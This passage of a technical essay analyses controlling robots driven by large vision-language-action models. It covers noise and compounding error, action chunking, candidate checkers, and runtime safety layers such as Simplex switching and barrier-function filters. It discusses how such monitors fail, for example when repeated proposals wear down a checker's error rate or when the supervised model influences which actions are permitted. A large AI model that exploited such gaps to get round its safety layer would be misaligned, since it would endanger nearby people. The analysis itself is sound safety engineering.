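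Real robots add variation beyond the randomness in a model's output. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that one trained copy of Diffusion Policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on a low-cost arm, but in only 2 of 10 on the same placements six days later. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the arm or the room may have changed between the two tests.

### When noise settles and when it grows

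Suppose a robot's hand is $x$ millimetres from its intended path. At each step the existing error is multiplied by $a$, and the model's output adds a random error $w$:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t$$

If the random errors are independent and have a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, and $a$ is between −1 and 1, the spread of $x$ settles at

$$s=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}$$

because at that size the shrinking of old errors exactly balances the arrival of new ones. The table starts with no error and adds noise of 1 millimetre per step.

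| $a$ | Spread after 50 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 mm | stays there |
| 0.9 | 2.3 mm | stays there |
| 1.0 | 7.1 mm | keeps growing slowly |
| 1.1 | 256 mm | grows exponentially |

At 50 steps a second, the last row reaches a quarter of a metre within a second. The noise is the same in every row, so whether it matters depends on the physics and the loops beneath the model. A 1-metre pendulum left to fall has an $a$ of about 1.06 at this rate. If a balance controller lowers $a$ to 0.9, the same noisy commands become tolerable.

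A steady error moves the hand further off target than random errors of the same size, because random errors partly cancel. If the model's output is wrong by 1 millimetre in the same direction at every step, the hand ends up $1/(1-a)$ millimetres off, which is 10 millimetres when $a$ is 0.9. A VLA draws its noise once per chunk, so errors within a chunk probably tend to point the same way, and the result would lie between the 2.3 millimetres for independent errors and the 10 for steady ones. Fixing the seed could increase the error if it made errors that used to vary between calls always point the same way.

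Control theorists use a more general version of this condition, called incremental stability. It compares two runs of the same machine, with states $x$ and $x'$ and commands $u$ and $u'$:

$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

When $\rho$ is below 1, the effects of a different starting point and of any past difference in commands fade over time. Setting $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$ gives the earlier figure, a final gap of at most ten times the largest difference in commands.

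### Staying close to the demonstrations

The model's errors can also depend on where the robot is, which the discussion so far has ignored. Most VLAs learn by imitating recordings of people doing the task, and a small mistake can take the robot to a position that none of the recordings contain. The next command is then likely to be worse. This problem, called compounding error, can occur even without sampling noise.

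Block and colleagues prove that a stabilizing lower layer can contain it. Their model outputs a sequence of simple controllers instead of bare commands. Each has the form

$$u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the planned state, $\bar u$ the planned command, and $K$ the strength with which the controller pushes the robot back towards the plan. If these controllers make the motion incrementally stable near every demonstration, then at any given time

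$$P(\text{robot is off by more than }\varepsilon)\;\le\; H\gamma(\varepsilon)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_h$$

$H$ is the number of chunks, and $p_h$ is the chance that chunk $h$ differs noticeably from what a demonstrator would have done. $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ measures how much the model's probabilities for each plan change when the robot's recent states change by $\varepsilon$. "Off" means away from a matching demonstration, so a robot that passes the obstacle on the left counts as correct if enough demonstrators did. The bound adds the terms for each chunk rather than multiplying them, so it grows only linearly with the length of the task.

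To keep $\gamma$ small, Block and colleagues add random noise to the model's observations during training and, unusually, while the robot is running. The noise makes the probabilities change gradually near the dividing line between left and right. Once the model has picked a side, the local controllers keep the robot on that side.

In tests on a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, a model trained on one demonstration with stabilizing controllers and plenty of added noise outperformed a model trained on ten demonstrations with neither. Without the controllers, the added noise quickly ruined performance. The comparison is slightly unequal because calculating the controllers requires a mathematical model of the drone, which the ten-demonstration version did not use. The results still illustrate the point of the simple equation, since the noise helped only when the controllers were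 present.

The theorem assumes smooth physics and a policy that receives the robot's full state, which a camera image may not fully reveal. Block and colleagues also describe stabilizing a robot through contact as an outstanding challenge, and contact is a large part of what robot hands do.

### Feedback that destabilizes a stable machine

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can be unsafe even on a machine that is already stable. They construct tasks in which the machine is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control, yet a smooth, deterministic copy of the demonstrator can drift exponentially away from the demonstrator's behavior.

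The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations and differ only in how they respond in a direction the demonstrations never explore. The learner has to choose a feedback gain $g$ for that direction. In one version of the example, each step multiplies an error there by $1.5+g$ on the first machine and by $g-0.875$ on the second. A gain of −1.5 removes the error in one step on the first machine but more than doubles its size at each step on the second. The best compromise, about −0.31, makes the error grow by 19 per cent a step on both.

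Both machines would have been stable without any commands. On the first machine, copying the demonstrator's correct response in the familiar direction cancels an interaction that kept the other direction stable.

In the general theorem, the error when the robot runs is at least a constant times

$$\min\bigl(1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \text{a ceiling}\bigr)$$

where $H$ is now the number of time steps and $\epsilon_n$ is the achievable error on the demonstrations, which shrinks as their number $n$ grows. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The result applies to every learning method that uses only demonstrations and produces a smooth policy whose command depends on the current state, even if the policy adds the same random noise everywhere. If the machine itself may be unstable, the factor becomes $2^H$ and no kind of policy escapes it. These are worst cases, so they do not mean that a typical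 robot will fail this way, and demonstrations that cover enough nearby states avoid the problem.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the stable version. As training went on, the policies trained by ordinary imitation predicted the demonstrator's actions better but performed the task worse. Purely random commands did worse than the trained policies at first, but their errors never built up, and they eventually outperformed every trained policy. So on a stable machine, noise can be less dangerous than feedback learned from too little data.

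### Longer chunks and shakier demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is to execute actions in chunks. Engineers usually justify chunking by saying that large models are slow, but the paper shows that it also protects against bad feedback. While a chunk runs, the model does not react to the robot's state, so a stable machine's error has time to shrink before the model can amplify it.

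Suppose each new decision can magnify an error fivefold, and the machine shrinks errors by 10 per cent a step. The error falls overall if

$$5\times0.9^{\ell}<1$$

which requires a chunk of at least 16 steps. If the magnification is tenfold, 22 steps are enough. The theorem has the same logarithmic form, and it concerns the number of actions that the robot executes, not the number that the model predicts. With long enough chunks, the error on the task is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

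The theorem also requires that the learned policy would be stable on the machine it implicitly assumes, which need not match the real one. The real machine must be stable without the policy. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot arm usually meets this condition because a fast tracking controller sits between the policy's position targets and the motors. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no such controller, executing chunks severely harmed performance.

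The other remedy also works on unstable machines, provided their physics is smooth and the demonstrator can stabilize them. In some demonstrations, the experimenters add noise to the commands the machine executes but record the commands the demonstrator intended. The data then include small deviations and the correct responses to them. With a mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations, the error bound grows only in proportion to task length. On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert for new corrections, whereas recording the noisy commands instead failed badly.

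### What this adds to the rate claim

These theorems give a reason for a fast inner loop other than latency. A large model that responded every millisecond could still destabilize a robot if it had learned its feedback from too few situations. In the cases the theorems cover, a stable inner loop avoids this when a slower model above it outputs chunks of actions that are carried out without revision. This supports the rate claim even if large models become very fast. The theorems do not favour hand-written controllers, because Block and colleagues allow the stabilizing layer to be learned.

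The sensible choice is a chunk just long enough for errors to fade, because Zhang and colleagues find little benefit in longer ones. Their analysis also assumes no outside disturbances, such as a knock, and a robot that commits to longer chunks takes longer to respond to them.

The inner loop also stabilizes only what it controls. A servo returns a joint to its target, but a cup that the arm has nudged along a table stays where it is. Since $a$ is about 1 for the cup's position, repeated nudges slowly add up, and only a layer that receives images can correct them. Waiting to correct is worse for a ball rolling towards the edge of the table, because the ball keeps moving in the meantime.

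A bound on how far a model's motion can deviate from a demonstrator's does not prove that the motion is safe, because the demonstrated motion itself could hit someone in a different room.

### Drawing several motions and choosing one

Randomness also has advantages. Zhang and Deng note that a network trained to output a single best number merges several valid actions into one compromise, whereas diffusion and flow matching can reproduce the whole range. A robot that samples from this range passes an obstacle on one side or the other instead of steering into it.

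Randomness can stabilize a machine that no smooth, deterministic rule can. In another example from Simchowitz and colleagues, an error grows by a factor $r$ at each step, but the learner does not know whether the error also changes sign. A policy that guesses the sign at random at each step cancels the error half the time and multiplies it by $2r$ otherwise. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is below one in a thousand. But if $r$ is 1.1, an error that does remain is more than 2,600 times its original size, a risk few engineers would accept in a robot near people.

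A more practical use is to draw several candidate motions and check them before moving. If each candidate is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $M$ is good is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

For $p=0.5$ and four candidates this is 94 per cent. The robot gains that much only if the checker always recognises a good candidate.

Wang and colleagues built a checker with 3.9 million parameters for models like π0.5. One part condenses the robot's recent images and actions into a summary, and the other scores how well each candidate chunk continues from it. In training, the good example was the demonstrator's actual next chunk. The bad examples were chunks from other moments of the same demonstration, which train the checker to reject a switch of plan, and crude chunks that the model generated with too few refining passes. The checker can also steer the candidates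 while the model is still refining them.

With four candidates, success rose from 73.2 to 79.8 per cent on the altered household tasks and from 72.3 to 81.3 per cent on seven two-armed tasks, all in simulation. Picking one of the four at random gave 74.3 and 73.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the checking. On the household tasks, eight candidates did no better than four, and sixteen did slightly worse, presumably because a larger set gives an imperfect checker more chances to choose badly. Steering a single candidate cut success to 55.9 per cent.

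Wang and colleagues then measured task scores and latency on a real robot, with 30 trials for each entry.

| Set-up | Bottle into bag | Carry a cup of water | Pour water | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.7 | 79.8 | 40.5 | 95 ms |
| With checking | 67.2 | 87.2 | 69.8 | 119 ms |
| With checking and steering | 69.3 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 160 ms |

Scores varied so much between trials that only the improvement in pouring is clearly more than chance. The base model sometimes stopped pouring before the cup was empty, and its motion sometimes wavered and spilled water. Checking alone produced almost all of the benefit and added 24 milliseconds.

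The 24 milliseconds that checking adds don't delay this robot by an extra control step. It takes 15 commands a second, and the base model finishes within two control steps with or without checking. At 50 commands a second, checking would add one step of delay and steering would add three. Because checking slows the large model, it strengthens the case for putting a faster controller beneath it.

With unfamiliar camera positions, checking raised success from 41.8 to 48.4 per cent. This matched the average gain, but the robot still failed more than half the time. All four candidates come from the same model and the same image, so if the model gets the cup's position wrong, they may all be bad.

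## What a verified controller can and cannot guarantee

If a large model misjudges where a cup is, every motion it proposes may fail in the same way, so the robot needs a check that does not rely on that model. Supporters of the authority claim want a fast controller with proved properties to provide that check. Some designs switch to a simple controller when danger is near, and others correct each command before it reaches the motors. The proofs behind both are sound, but they assume that the sensors are accurate and that the robot can always stop or turn aside, and real robots often don't meet those conditions.

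### Switching to a simpler controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, the best-known switching design, in 2001. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when the machine nears an unsafe state (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A monitor makes the switch. The aim, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than make that controller verifiable. A variant, Black-Box Simplex, does not need access to the controller's internals (*PIER*, 2026), so it would suit a VLA with billions of weights.

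The monitor has to switch early, because a moving arm cannot stop at once. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. If the monitor checks every $T$ seconds, it may leave the learned controller in charge only when

$$\{\text{all states the robot could reach within } T\}\subseteq R$$

Suppose the simple controller does nothing except brake. A robot that moves at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $a$ and reacts after a time $t$ needs a distance of

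$$d = v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared travels 0.10 metres while braking. The last column of the table adds the distance a person covers by walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume, until the robot has stopped.

| Reaction time | Robot's stopping distance | Gap needed if a person approaches |
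|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.10 m | 0.42 m |
| 50 ms | 0.15 m | 0.55 m |
| 130 ms | 0.23 m | 0.76 m |
| 300 ms | 0.40 m | 1.20 m |

At the same speed, a robot whose model takes 300 milliseconds to react needs four times the stopping distance of one whose safety layer reacts in 1 millisecond. The robot with the slow model can also stop within 0.10 metres if it slows to 0.3 metres a second. A fast safety layer therefore lets the robot work faster near people, which matters a great deal in a factory and less in a quiet kitchen.

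The 1-millisecond row is also optimistic, because the reaction time includes the sensor's delay. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) ran a safety layer 150 times a second on a real arm, but the laser scanners delivered at most 20 scans a second. A hand that appears just after a scan can go undetected for 50 milliseconds, however fast the controller is.

### Correcting each command

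Braking is a crude response when a small detour would do. A filter based on a control barrier function makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. With $h$ again positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, the filter solves this problem at every step:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

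Here $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the large model's command, $f$ describes how the robot moves without a command, and $g$ describes the effect of a command. The constraint is the earlier limit on how quickly $h$ may fall, with a constant $\alpha$ in place of the general function and no margin for error. If the model's command satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it unchanged.

For a robot heading straight for a wall, $h$ can be the distance $d$ to the wall and the command can be the speed $v$. The constraint then reduces to

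$$v\le\alpha\,d$$

With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre a second until it is 10 centimetres away, and must slow to 0.1 metres a second by the time it is 1 centimetre away. This assumes the robot reaches each commanded speed immediately. To follow the rule from 1 metre a second, it must brake at $\alpha v$, or 10 metres per second squared, twice what the robot in the stopping example can manage. That robot needs an $\alpha$ of 5 and has to start slowing at 20 centimetres.

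Takayama and colleagues point out that such filters can also fail between updates. If the robot near the wall holds its speed for a time $T$, its distance from the wall becomes $d(1-\alpha T)$. If $\alpha$ is 10, a filter that updates less than ten times a second can let the robot hit the wall even though every calculation is correct.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) limits its full guarantee to cases where the hazard stays still, the software has the exact state and shape of everything, the robot starts safe, and a safe command always exists. When no safe command exists, designs differ. The system in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) triggers an emergency stop. Agarwal's software executes the VLA's command uncorrected. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has a slack term that lets it violate the constraint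 with a penalty. Anyone who relies on a "verified" filter needs to know which of these it does, because the robot most needs protection when no safe command exists.

### Filters under large models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a barrier filter under π0.5 and tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks they built with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. A vision-language model first names the object most likely to get in the way. A detector and depth cameras locate that object, and the software encloses it in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another. The function $h$ measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. Solving for the safe command takes 0.36 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the VLA's computing time in their set-up.

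Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They compute $h$ for all the free space around the robot by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f<0 \ \text{ in free space},\qquad h=0 \ \text{ on every surface}$$

In two dimensions, the solution resembles a stretched membrane that the obstacles hold down at their edges while air pushes it up everywhere else. One equation can cover any number of obstacles of any shape, but solving it on a fine grid takes a lot of computation. On a grid with 1-centimetre spacing across a 2.4-metre cube, each update took 262 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, longer than many VLA calls. A 3-centimetre grid, with a small 1-centimetre grid where the robot was working, took 8.5 milliseconds.

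The next table compares π0.5 with and without a filter. Park and colleagues used SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, and the figures here are averages over their four groups of tasks. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the path of a real Franka arm and ran each task 20 times.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
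|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, simulation | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Huang, Chang and colleagues, sponge into basket, real arm | 100% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Huang, Chang and colleagues, closing a drawer, real arm | 100% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

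In simulation, the filters often helped the robot finish its task. Hu and colleagues explain that an unprotected arm knocks over objects, which may then hide the one it needs to pick up. On the real arm, the filter prevented every collision but also almost every success. It pushed the arm off the direct path, into positions that π0.5 had not encountered in training, and the model could not recover. GR00T N1.5, tested in the same way, did better. With the filter, its success rate rose from 35 to 40 per cent on the sponge task and fell from 70 to 40 per cent on the drawer task.

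Huang, Chang and colleagues next changed the training data but kept the same filter. They replaced most of the direct demonstrations with an equal number of varied ones, in which the operator reached the goal along a curved path or by passing beside or over an obstacle. With the filter running, the retrained π0.5 succeeded in 65 to 90 per cent of trials and never collided. Without it, the retrained models still collided in 20 to 35 per cent of trials with familiar obstacles and 50 to 65 per cent with unfamiliar ones, so the filter was still necessary. These results also suggest that an engineer can make any existing model safe by adding such a filter, as is usually claimed, but may have to retrain the model to keep it useful.

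Filtering can reduce task success in simulation too. On the SafeLIBERO tasks that varied the object to be picked up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cut the success rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Many failures occurred when the filter blocked the VLA from touching an object it was trying to grasp. But the rate of collision-free success nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent, so most of the lost successes were runs in which the robot had hit something.

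### A proof about the wrong position

Wilkinson and colleagues still saw collisions in simulation, even with noiseless sensing. Some obstacles were never in view, and objects sometimes slipped in the gripper, which changed the shape the filter had to protect. An artifact of the simulator also caused collisions. Ignoring the held object altogether raised the collision rate from 8.8 to 23.3 per cent.

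Moving obstacles cause more trouble. Park and colleagues compared their filter with one that had perfect obstacle positions at the start of each run but never updated them. When the obstacles moved, collisions occurred in 70.8 per cent of runs with the outdated filter, compared with 76.3 per cent with no filter. The outdated filter's mathematics was still valid, but it was applied to positions the obstacles had left.

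Keeping the positions current takes time. The complete safety layer of Park and colleagues needed 49 milliseconds per step, within a budget of 50, and more than half of that time went to detecting objects and measuring their depth. The fastest version of π0.5 on a Jetson takes 44 milliseconds. A safety layer that depends on cameras may therefore be no faster than the large model it supervises. It is most reliably faster when it uses joint angles, forces and other quantities that simple sensors measure directly.

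Agarwal saves computing time by tracking the hazard's motion between camera images instead of detecting it afresh. The software updates the hazard's position every fifth control step, or four times a second. In simulations with hazards that mostly moved at 5 centimetres a second, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of runs, and success without a collision rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few runs. A collision in more than a quarter of simulated runs would still be unacceptable if the hazard were a child's hand. Agarwal presents the reduction as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

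### Keeping the proof when the model changes

Much of the appeal of a separate safety layer is that engineers could retrain or replace the large model without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true and find that a common way of checking commands fails.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an unsafe motion 5 per cent of the time. If the model can propose another motion after each rejection, and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it eventually accepts an unsafe one after $k$ unsafe proposals is

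$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

The chance that the checker wrongly accepts at least one proposal is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after fifty. This can happen without anyone attacking the checker, because drawing several candidates and keeping one that passes is a normal way to use a large model. Retrying adds no risk if the checker's errors all coincide, but a designer can seldom count on that.

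Wan and colleagues prove that the solution is to certify a whole set of permitted actions at once. The relevant error is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action, and a model that chooses the worst action in the set cannot make it larger. A barrier filter already works this way when it has the full state and a correct model of the robot, since its constraint defines the permitted set. Over a run of $N$ decisions,

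$$P(\text{violation})\le\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bar\alpha_t+\eta$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the chance of an unsafe set at step $t$ and $\eta$ covers failures of the fallback controller. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour. To keep the sum below 1 per cent for that hour, the error at each step must be below about one in seven million, unless the designer can bound the sensing error for the whole run together.

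The theorem also requires that the large model have no other route to the motors and no influence over which actions the checker permits. Several of the filters tested under VLAs do not meet this second condition. Park and colleagues use one of π0.5's internal attention patterns to identify which object the robot is reaching for, then exempt that object from the list of obstacles, because the robot could not otherwise pick it up. This takes under a millisecond and usually identifies the right object. But if π0.5 reaches for the wrong object, the filter is likely to exempt the wrong object too. In the systems of Hu and colleagues and Agarwal, the filter has final control over each command, but a separate, unverified vision-language model identifies the hazard it guards against.

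### Proofs for small networks

The verified controller can itself be a neural network if it is small enough. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, train a network to follow a planner's path, together with a second network $V$ that works like an energy function. They want a guarantee that the tracking error $e$ never leaves a known region, for which it is enough that

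$$V(e)\ge 1\;\Rightarrow\;\dot V(e)<0$$

for every planner command and every disturbance within stated limits. Whenever the error reaches the boundary $V=1$, it has to shrink again. The planner can then keep that much clearance from every obstacle.

Training on samples makes the condition likely to hold, but it may still fail between the samples. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints therefore searches for any combination of error, command and disturbance that breaks the condition. If it finds a counterexample, the team adds it to the training data and trains again. If the solver establishes that none exists, the condition is proved for the range of values searched, within the solver's numerical precision.

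This works because the inputs are a handful of numbers. Many networks are built from units that each switch between two linear rules, so a network with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ cases to check. That is about a million cases for 20 units and roughly $10^{90}$ for 300. Solvers can rule out huge numbers of cases at once, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with network size, and π0.5 has billions of parameters.

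Verification also needs a precise statement to prove, which a faster solver would not provide. "The tracking error stays below 2 centimetres" is a precise condition on a few numbers. But even a small camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images in which a person's hand is near the gripper. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends verified safety limits around them while they run. Corsi, Kim and Fox avoid the problem by giving their small verified network input from a few dedicated safety sensors instead of images.

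### Robots that cannot simply stop

Simplex needs a fallback that is always safe. Braking usually qualifies for an arm on a bench, but for a humanoid, whether stopping is safe depends on how the robot stops.

Take the earlier humanoid with its mass 1 metre above its ankles and 10 centimetres of foot in front of them. Suppose it is leaning forward by 2 degrees when a safety circuit cuts the power, and its joints lock but its ankles go limp. The support position it would need to recover starts at 3.5 centimetres in front of the ankle and moves away as

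$$3.5\ \text{cm}\times e^{pt},\qquad p=\sqrt{g/l}\approx3.1\ \text{per second}$$

After about a third of a second, this point has passed the end of the foot, and restoring the power no longer helps unless the robot takes a step.

A safer stop would halt the arms and the walking but leave the balance controller running. That controller would then be part of the fallback, so any safety proof would have to cover it. On Figure's robot, balance is handled by System 0, a learned network without a published proof. Engineers could verify a simpler controller that only stands still or kneels, but its set $R$ would exclude many states that occur in ordinary walking, such as the middle of a long stride. The monitor would have to intervene before every such stride, or the robot would have to walk very cautiously.

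### Hazards that distance does not measure

A filter that checks speed, force and clearance will let a robot hand a child a cup of bleach or a cup of water, because the two have the same shape. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, which concerns two-armed robots, gives another example of handling liquids above electronics.

A fast filter can enforce such a rule if software can express it as a region to avoid. For example, the space above a laptop can be off-limits whenever the robot holds an open cup. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter to accept many constraints stated in words. The filter reduced collisions, but robots using the versions that worked from camera images still collided often when grabbing and wiping. The versions that received exact object positions were more reliable.

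No filter can act on a difference that its sensors do not register. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that call for opposite decisions:

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge1$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the chance of permitting the unsafe action, $\beta$ is the chance of refusing the safe one, and $\delta$ measures how far the sensor readings differ between the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If bleach and water look identical to the sensors, $\delta$ is 0, and a filter that lets bleach through at most 1 per cent of the time must then refuse water at least 99 per cent of the time. To do better, the robot needs more information, such as a record of which bottle someone poured from, and more computing power or a better proof would not help.

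Large models are well suited to using that kind of information, and there is often plenty of time to act on it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the danger and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds. A response time of half a second would be fast enough, whereas a joint servo runs at 1,000 cycles a second but cannot detect the danger.

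Google DeepMind's reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop a robot when a person comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a humanoid under its control resumed work only once the area was clear. The model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on tests of human proximity and of following safety instructions. According to Parada, a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether such a model refuses unsafe requests to the VLA below it and asks a human for help when uncertain.

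These abilities are not enough for a dependable emergency stop. On a separate test of locating the exact moment of an event in a video, ER 2's average error was 0.96 seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre a second covers almost a metre in that time, although the test does not measure reaction time. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests whether language models directing a humanoid follow five safety rules, including one that forbids movement within half a metre of a person. Another rule requires the robot to stop when its camera disconnects. The test allows 500 milliseconds for the round trip to a cloud server, although a fixed monitor could respond at once.

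Google DeepMind wrote that the same kind of feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, transport or other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. A large model that watches for people therefore makes most sense as an additional way to stop the robot, alongside a simple sensor and a fixed rule that can still stop it without the model.

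### What safety rules ask of learned components

European law addresses learned components most directly. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour before sale if they perform safety functions. It also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and space. A VLA that only proposes motions, subject to a conventional safety function, would probably not need the independent assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to accept the authority claim, whether or not they accept the engineering argument.

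Industrial robots fall under ISO 10218, which grades safety functions by their reliability. A common requirement for a protective stop is performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Without a proof, a network would have to run for the 3 million failure-free hours calculated earlier to show that it meets this limit. A relay or a small safety processor can meet the same limit with duplicate parts whose failure rates are known.

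Vehicle rules focus on behaviour. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids foreseeable and preventable collisions and requires the manufacturer to justify the system's safety to an approval authority. The manufacturer may choose between learned and hand-written software. None of these three sets of rules requires a mathematical proof about a neural network.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes an adaptation of Simplex to driving that checks collision risk, road boundaries and the availability of a fallback manoeuvre before the car carries out a plan. NVIDIA has brought a similar arrangement to market in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it presented in January 2026. A learned network that turns camera input into driving decisions does most of the driving, and a conventional driving program runs beside it. A separate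 evaluator lets the learned network drive when confidence in the situation is high and otherwise switches to the conventional program.

This differs from Simplex because the conventional program has to recognise lanes, cars and pedestrians, which makes it far too complicated for the kind of proof that covers a servo. Its advantage is that engineers can inspect and test its rules one by one. The evaluator must also detect when the learned network is in a situation it can't handle, which is hard. The car's human driver remains responsible for supervising both programs, so a good safety record on the road would be evidence that the software and driver are safe together.

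## What is gained and lost by splitting a controller into layers

Any boundary between layers can lose information, as when a message gives a cup's position but not how full it is. In return, each layer can run at its own speed, and engineers can train, replace and check it separately.

### What the slow layer sends

Robot builders use four main kinds of message. The table applies them to carrying a full cup to a table.

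| Message | For the cup | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Put the full cup on the table" | path, speed, grip force |
| Path | points for the hand to pass through | grip force, and often timing |
| Goal picture | an image of the cup on the table | the route, the forces |
| Learned vector | a list of numbers from inside the slow model | depends on training, and nobody can read it |

*ESI* (2026) describes a typical use of text, in which a language model fills in a short form with the arm, object, destination and desired orientation. This produces instructions such as "Left arm: Rotate pen to tip downward". The VLA that receives the instruction still has to work out the motion. Text is useful because people can read it and almost any language model can write it. *WayTrace* (2026), a navigation system for city streets, uses text between its planner and the robot for these reasons,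 and needs no earlier visit to the area.

A goal picture shows where things should end up, but it may omit contact conditions that a camera cannot show, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. For example, a cup standing on the table can look almost the same as one the gripper is still holding there.

Learned vectors, such as those that Helix's large model passes down, can carry any information that helped in training. HiRT, an early design of this type, pairs a slow vision-language model with a fast vision policy. Another survey with the same title, *Physical AI* (2026), reports that HiRT doubled the control rate and raised success on moving tasks from 48 to 75 per cent, with similar results on static ones. *ZimaBlue* (2026) passes much more than one vector. Its slow model, with 5 billion parameters, shares stored results from its internal layers, which a fast model with 0.5 billion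 parameters combines with the latest observation.

Only a network trained on such messages can use them, so replacing the large model usually means retraining the small, fast one. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SaiVLA-0*, put a small adapter network between the two. Changing the large model then requires a new adapter, and changing the robot requires only a new fast network. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

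Even the effect of a position target depends on the layer below. Zhang and Deng note that a target is correct only for the servo gains used in training, because a stiffer servo turns the same target into a larger force. A few policies reduce this ambiguity by sending the desired stiffness along with the position.

### Readable messages and final authority

A safety layer can check a readable plan before the robot moves. Software can compare each point of a proposed path with a map of obstacles, and a simple rule can reject an instruction to carry an open cup over a laptop. Nobody can write such a rule for numbers from inside a network, so the check has to wait until the fast layer turns them into commands. The authority claim doesn't require readable messages, because a filter on the final commands works with any kind. But a readable message can reveal a problem seconds earlier, while the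 robot still has room to slow down or turn.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, built a simulated car in which every message is readable. A vision-language model on the car lists nearby objects with their distances and directions. From this list, a language model in a data centre produces a short series of directives: left, right or keep. A search algorithm then looks for the cheapest path on a grid, and the directives change the cost of each step from $s$ to $s'$:

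$$g(s')=g(s)+c_{\text{geom}}+c_{\text{sem}}$$

Here $g$ is the cost of the path so far and $c_{\text{geom}}$ is the ordinary cost of the step. The term $c_{\text{sem}}$ is negative when the step carries out the current directive and large when the step contradicts it. The search can therefore delay a left turn that an obstacle makes impractical, but a valid path must eventually complete every directive. Finally, a model predictive controller follows the path by repeatedly optimising the next three seconds of motion, while keeping a minimum distance from obstacles.

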